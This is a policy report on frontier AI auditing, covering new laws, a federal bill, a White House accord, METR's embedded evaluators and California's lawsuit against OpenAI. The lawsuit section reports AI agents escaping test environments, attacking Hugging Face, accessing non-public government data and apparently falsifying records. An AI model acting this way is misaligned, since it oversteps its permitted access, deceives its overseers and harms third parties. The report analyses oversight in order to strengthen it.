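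The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest mentions no such period. An auditor could therefore apparently start negotiating for a job with a company right after giving it a favourable report, unless other rules on independence prevented it.

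Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws build infrastructure for audit requirements that are likely to follow. California has, in effect, started to regulate auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The bill's sponsors want national standards instead of rules that vary by state.

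Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify whether developers adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

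In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI supported the bill's audit requirement (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was still before Congress at the time and would impose no duties unless it became law.

Illinois can let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires independent audits and incident reports that are at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate the Illinois Act. Congress could still override the state's law, even with a weaker one.

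### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack other systems;
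- give an internal team the power to check that the controls and monitoring work, and to see that problems are fixed;
- work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the outside auditors.

The accord sets up a stronger oversight structure than SB 53 because it includes an outside check and a reporting line to the board. But it doesn't require the internal team to be independent of management, so a company could give the job to the safety team that designed the controls. The outside reports go to the board committee, and companies don't commit to publishing them.

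According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. They also accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under its terms. The company might face a penalty under other laws if it misled people about its compliance. For example, a signatory that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor but had never appointed one could be accused of deceiving its customers.

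### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under agreements with developers. The US center signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. Government testing is useful because the testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack.

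The agreements do not let either body demand a model or block its release, so OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before the British institute had verified the model's final safeguards. The Commission has much stronger formal powers in Europe, but has had them only since August. A government may also have influence that isn't written into any agreement, as Dean Ball argued about Washington.

### California's suit against OpenAI

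On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case relies on two legal claims that were not designed for AI. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community.

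OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack. Bonta's office claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He also calls the company's promises about safety deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

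Bonta also described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

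OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, but counting every customer who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger one. In either case, an order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than the penalty.

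A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify, which voluntary investigations can't do. But it comes after the damage, may take years, and gives the company's lawyers a reason to discourage candid written criticism of its safety work. An audit could have examined the test environments before the agents escaped.

### Gaps that remain

Laws only partly cover internal deployment. Illinois requires developers to assess the risks of using their own models, send the state a summary every three months or on another agreed schedule, and let an auditor check their compliance once a year. But the Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company can use its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a report on it. No American law in the table requires an outsider to test a model before the company uses it internally.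 The EU's duties also apply mainly to models that reach the market, although the code expects signatories to assess risks during development.

Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied them. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

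It is also unclear whether Illinois law would have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. No public account describes injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The attack would probably have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Investigators did find falsified records, but it is debatable whether those met the definition.

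Nobody yet certifies the people who will do the Illinois audits. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with frontier safety experts, but the developer chooses the auditor. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry could come a year later. Even then, the registry may not cover an audit done only for Illinois.

The Act is just as unclear about what auditors can access. "Materials" clearly includes documents, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or experiments on the model, and it doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when the auditor and the company disagree. An auditor limited to documents could not rerun the company's tests or find out whether employees follow the written procedure. The European Commission can demand access to the model itself, but it uses this power for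 its own investigations, and outside evaluators can't rely on it for routine work.

The revenue threshold also leaves out some developers that might have dangerous models. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world, and Illinois would not require an audit. A fast-growing company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer in January 2029, and the audit requirement would take effect 90 days later. The company could release three major models in 2028 before it had to hire an auditor, if it kept to the industry's usual pace of one about every 110 days.

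## Are third-party auditors necessary for responsible development?

Illinois lawmakers decided that large AI developers need an outside auditor, while California lawmakers left the choice to the companies. Which state is right depends partly on what the auditor is for. Suppose a model answers ten of a thousand requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor could discover this, challenge managers who consider ten acceptable, convince a health ministry that the count is accurate, or stop the release. A company might need outsiders for one of these jobs but not the others.

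### Finding faults

Employees are better placed than third-party auditors to find faults because they can see every version of a model, read the logs and keep looking for months. If they lack a skill, the company can hire a specialist to work under its chief audit executive.

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for bringing in outside auditors. People in a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves, while a newcomer is more likely to speak up. Teams that expect an outside review may also build better safeguards earlier. But a company could get much of this benefit from internal auditors who work apart from the safety team. Government testers have found problems that developers then fixed, though a stronger internal team might also have found them.

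An internal team can't compare its company with others, however. If the monitoring systems at three developers all fail to detect the same trick, each company sees one odd incident, while an auditor who works with all three can see a pattern. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the METR team embedded there. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports talks about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These limits protect trade secrets but also prevent much of the comparison that only an outsider could make.

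### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work where appropriate, but does not replace it. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders might rerun its tests, ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just a general knowledge of microbiology, or check whether the results support the developer's conclusion.
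- Robustness means testing the same safety claim with the outsiders' own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who can design a test.

The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. It also accepts that internal assessors can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. That is sensible for finding faults, since a separate team in the same company may spot a badly designed test as easily as an outsider.

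Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that auditing should complement internal safety work, and the Forum's report doesn't cover auditing in their broader sense. The two disagree more about who decides when a company needs outsiders. The Forum leaves the timing and depth to the developer, and suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. But the developer judges that distance with its own tests. If those tests are weak, the developer will ask for little outside scrutiny just when it needs it most. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending a minimum level of audit for all frontier AI.

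### Correcting biased judgement

Internal auditors don't share a research team's deadline, so if a strong board backs them, they can stop the team from playing down a worrying result. They are less likely to correct a belief that the whole company holds. For example, staff at Larkfield, the invented developer, might believe that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones. If the auditors joined because they believed this too, and also own shares, they may find the case against a delay more convincing than an outsider would.

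An outsider is less likely to share the company's beliefs. METR, for example, challenged Anthropic's public account of how fast its research was accelerating. But outsiders can be biased too, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were. An evaluator that the company chose, and could deny access to its next model, may be more timid than an internal auditor who reports to directors the chief executive can't remove.

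Outsiders also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An internal audit team that knows about employees' concerns would make an outside auditor more useful.

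### Giving outsiders a reason to believe a claim

Brundage and colleagues base their case for third-party auditors mainly on trust. A company can't safely publish all its evidence, so outsiders have to rely on someone who has seen it. If that person works for the company, a careless developer can issue the same reassuring statement as a careful one while spending less on safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies have sound safeguards and 100 don't. Internal auditors approve 95 of the sound companies, but also 80 of the unsound ones, because their managers discourage bad news. A company they approve then has a 54 per cent chance of being sound (95 out of 175), barely more than the 50 per cent chance before the audit. If outside auditors approve the same 95 sound companies but only 30 unsound ones, a company they approve has a 76 per cent chance of being sound (95 out of 125).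 If they also approved 80 unsound companies, their approval would be no more informative than that of the internal auditors.

A company could try to earn trust without outside auditors by publishing its internal auditors' unfavorable findings. Readers had little reason to doubt OpenAI when it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had not verified GPT-5.5's final safeguards, because the admission made the company look worse. A claim that the safeguards work is harder to trust because it makes the company look better. Heavy penalties for false statements would make such a claim more credible, but only if someone with access to the evidence could discover a lie. That person could be a government investigator after an accident rather than an annual auditor. When the evidence is secret, internal auditors can't make the company's favorable claims credible on their own.

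If customers shared one credible audit, they also wouldn't each have to investigate the model themselves, which a small hospital couldn't do. Insurers could use the audit to price risks that some of them now refuse to cover.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that the case for third-party auditing doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. He points out that industries grew up to make electrical products and online payments safe, and that the people who built them weren't predicting catastrophe. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that uses audits, though no single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

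### Restraining a decision

Internal checks can restrain a company, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can also change the rules it sets for itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on the promises Anthropic withdrew, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder between AI companies and with governments. GovAI explains that under the new policy, Anthropic can report that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still go ahead.

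Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve this by itself, because the company can ignore the auditor too. Transformer argued after the release of GPT-5.5 that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. That argument supports giving the decision to an authority the company can't overrule, such as a regulator. The regulator would need evidence from inside the company, but could get it from its own experts or from private auditors.

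Third-party auditors are harder to replace when companies would hold back only if their competitors did the same. Suppose Larkfield and a rival agree not to let agents work unattended for days until both have better monitoring. Each can check itself, but neither will let the other's staff read its logs, so someone they both trust has to check both companies. Brundage hopes audits will create this kind of trust, so that no company can get ahead by cutting corners.

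### Should governments do the auditing?

A public authority with legal powers can demand access without negotiating, and it doesn't lose work if its findings annoy the company. It also answers to voters, who bear much of the risk. Anthropic's own analogy supports this view. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that regulators choose a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

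Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep enough specialists, and they argue that a single institution shouldn't control all oversight of AI. The staffing argument has weakened, because private evaluators are also short of staff and Transformer credits the British institute with "immense technical expertise". The worry about concentrated power is more serious. In April 2026, the Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while another government agency, the NSA, was reportedly using its Mythos Preview model. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that the government would judge it on safety alone.

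People who want government auditors agree with Brundage and colleagues that a company shouldn't be the only one checking its own work, so the dispute is about which outsiders should audit it.

### The "fabricated option"

In 2024, Anthropic's critics argued online that the company should commit to strong third-party audits. An Anthropic employee replied that nobody could yet do them, and that third-party audit felt like "a fabricated option", meaning a choice that exists only in the imagination. Anthropic had instead promised to seek feedback from outside experts and to fund new evaluators.

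The employee cited METR's own account of its work, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which states that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found.

METR accepted that it lacked the capacity to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it considered companies' unwillingness to provide access and information a bigger obstacle. It also suggested easier work, such as reviewing a developer's test plan, going through a checklist of good practice, or having a METR employee observe the developer from inside.

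METR has since done versions of all three. It reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, used a checklist when it evaluated GPT-5, and placed six employees at Anthropic in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. The employee may have been right that nobody could do a full audit in 2024. But METR needed the companies' permission for much of its work since then, which supports METR's reply.

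### Too few auditors and an immature science

METR's new access hasn't solved the shortage of evaluators. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord took in a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough even for one company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns of "sampling error dressed up as assurance" and predicts that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

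Auditors in every industry work from samples, so a small team can be useful if it chooses what to examine and tells readers how much it left out. It could check a few important claims properly but not vouch for the whole company. Training more auditors will take time, and Brundage himself worries that high demand could lead to many poor audits by firms trying to meet deadlines and make a profit.

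Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Outside auditors can't show that a model is safe if nobody knows how to do so. But they can still make many useful checks with existing methods, such as establishing whether the company tested the version it released or whether anyone read last month's alerts.

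That reply is weaker for the claim people care about most, that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. An auditor can still show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, as METR did with Anthropic in May 2026. For now, outside auditors are probably better at exposing overconfidence than at certifying safety. Immature methods also make a company's own assurances less reliable, so they are a poor reason to trust internal checks alone.

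Waiting for the science to mature also carries risks. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States made drug approval mandatory only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought commercial flying needed them.

### Can an audit do harm?

An audit can leave people worse informed than no audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which a bad audit lends credibility to a faulty system. A badly designed standard can contribute to this by letting auditors comply without achieving what its creators wanted. For example, researchers have found that an audit can meet New York City's legal requirements for auditing AI hiring tools without fully assessing bias.

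This danger is greater with outside auditors because people trust them more. In the earlier example, suppose readers think the outside auditors approve only 30 of the unsound companies, when they approve 80. Readers will then put the chance that an approved company is sound at 76 per cent, when the evidence justifies only 54 per cent. A hospital that relies on the higher figure might drop some of its own checks. METR had this worry in 2024, when it wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public of anything alarming.

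The AI Assurance Levels are meant to prevent such misunderstandings, and METR promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic. Both should help an insurer who reads the report, but probably not a customer who sees only the words "independently assessed" in an advertisement. The objection is therefore strongest against audits whose limits are hard to find or understand. It is a weaker argument against having audits at all, since the public would then have only the company's reassurances.

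### A careful developer without auditors and a reckless one with them

If no competent outside auditors existed, nobody could fairly blame Larkfield for not hiring one. It could still strengthen its internal audit, publish the evidence it safely could, and leave a wider safety margin because nobody else had checked its work. The EU's code asks for similar caution from developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Larkfield could also give promising evaluators money and access to help end the shortage. Many people would call that responsible, although some would say Larkfield shouldn't build its most dangerous models until somebody else could check them.

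Suppose a reckless competitor hires a respected evaluator to test one model's knowledge of biological weapons. The test is sound and the model passes. The company also runs hundreds of newer agents internally without any monitoring, but the evaluator wasn't hired to examine those. The company can truthfully advertise an independent assessment and may look more responsible than Larkfield.

Readers can't tell the two companies apart without knowing the auditor's terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI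 denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. METR got fairly strong publication rights at Anthropic, but evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

### Disputes about facts and about who is owed proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how often outsiders find faults that good internal auditors would miss, how many teams can do the work, and whether readers trust audits too much. The 2024 exchange was mostly about facts like these, and the answer has changed as evaluators have gained access and experience.

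Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose Larkfield's internal auditors conclude that its safeguards against biological weapons are sound, and everyone agrees they are 99 per cent likely to be right. One person may call Larkfield responsible because it did the work well. Another may say that people who could die in an epidemic are entitled to a check by someone who doesn't work for Larkfield, however good its own auditors are.

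The Forum and Brundage and colleagues differ partly in focus. The Forum concentrates on when an outside assessment would help manage risk, while Brundage and colleagues start from the people who would be harmed and have little power to examine or challenge the company's decisions. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), critics compare letting AI companies write their own rules to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. A drug company's scientists may well know more about a medicine than the regulator does, but patients still have a claim to an independent check, and that claim is stronger the more harm the medicine could do.
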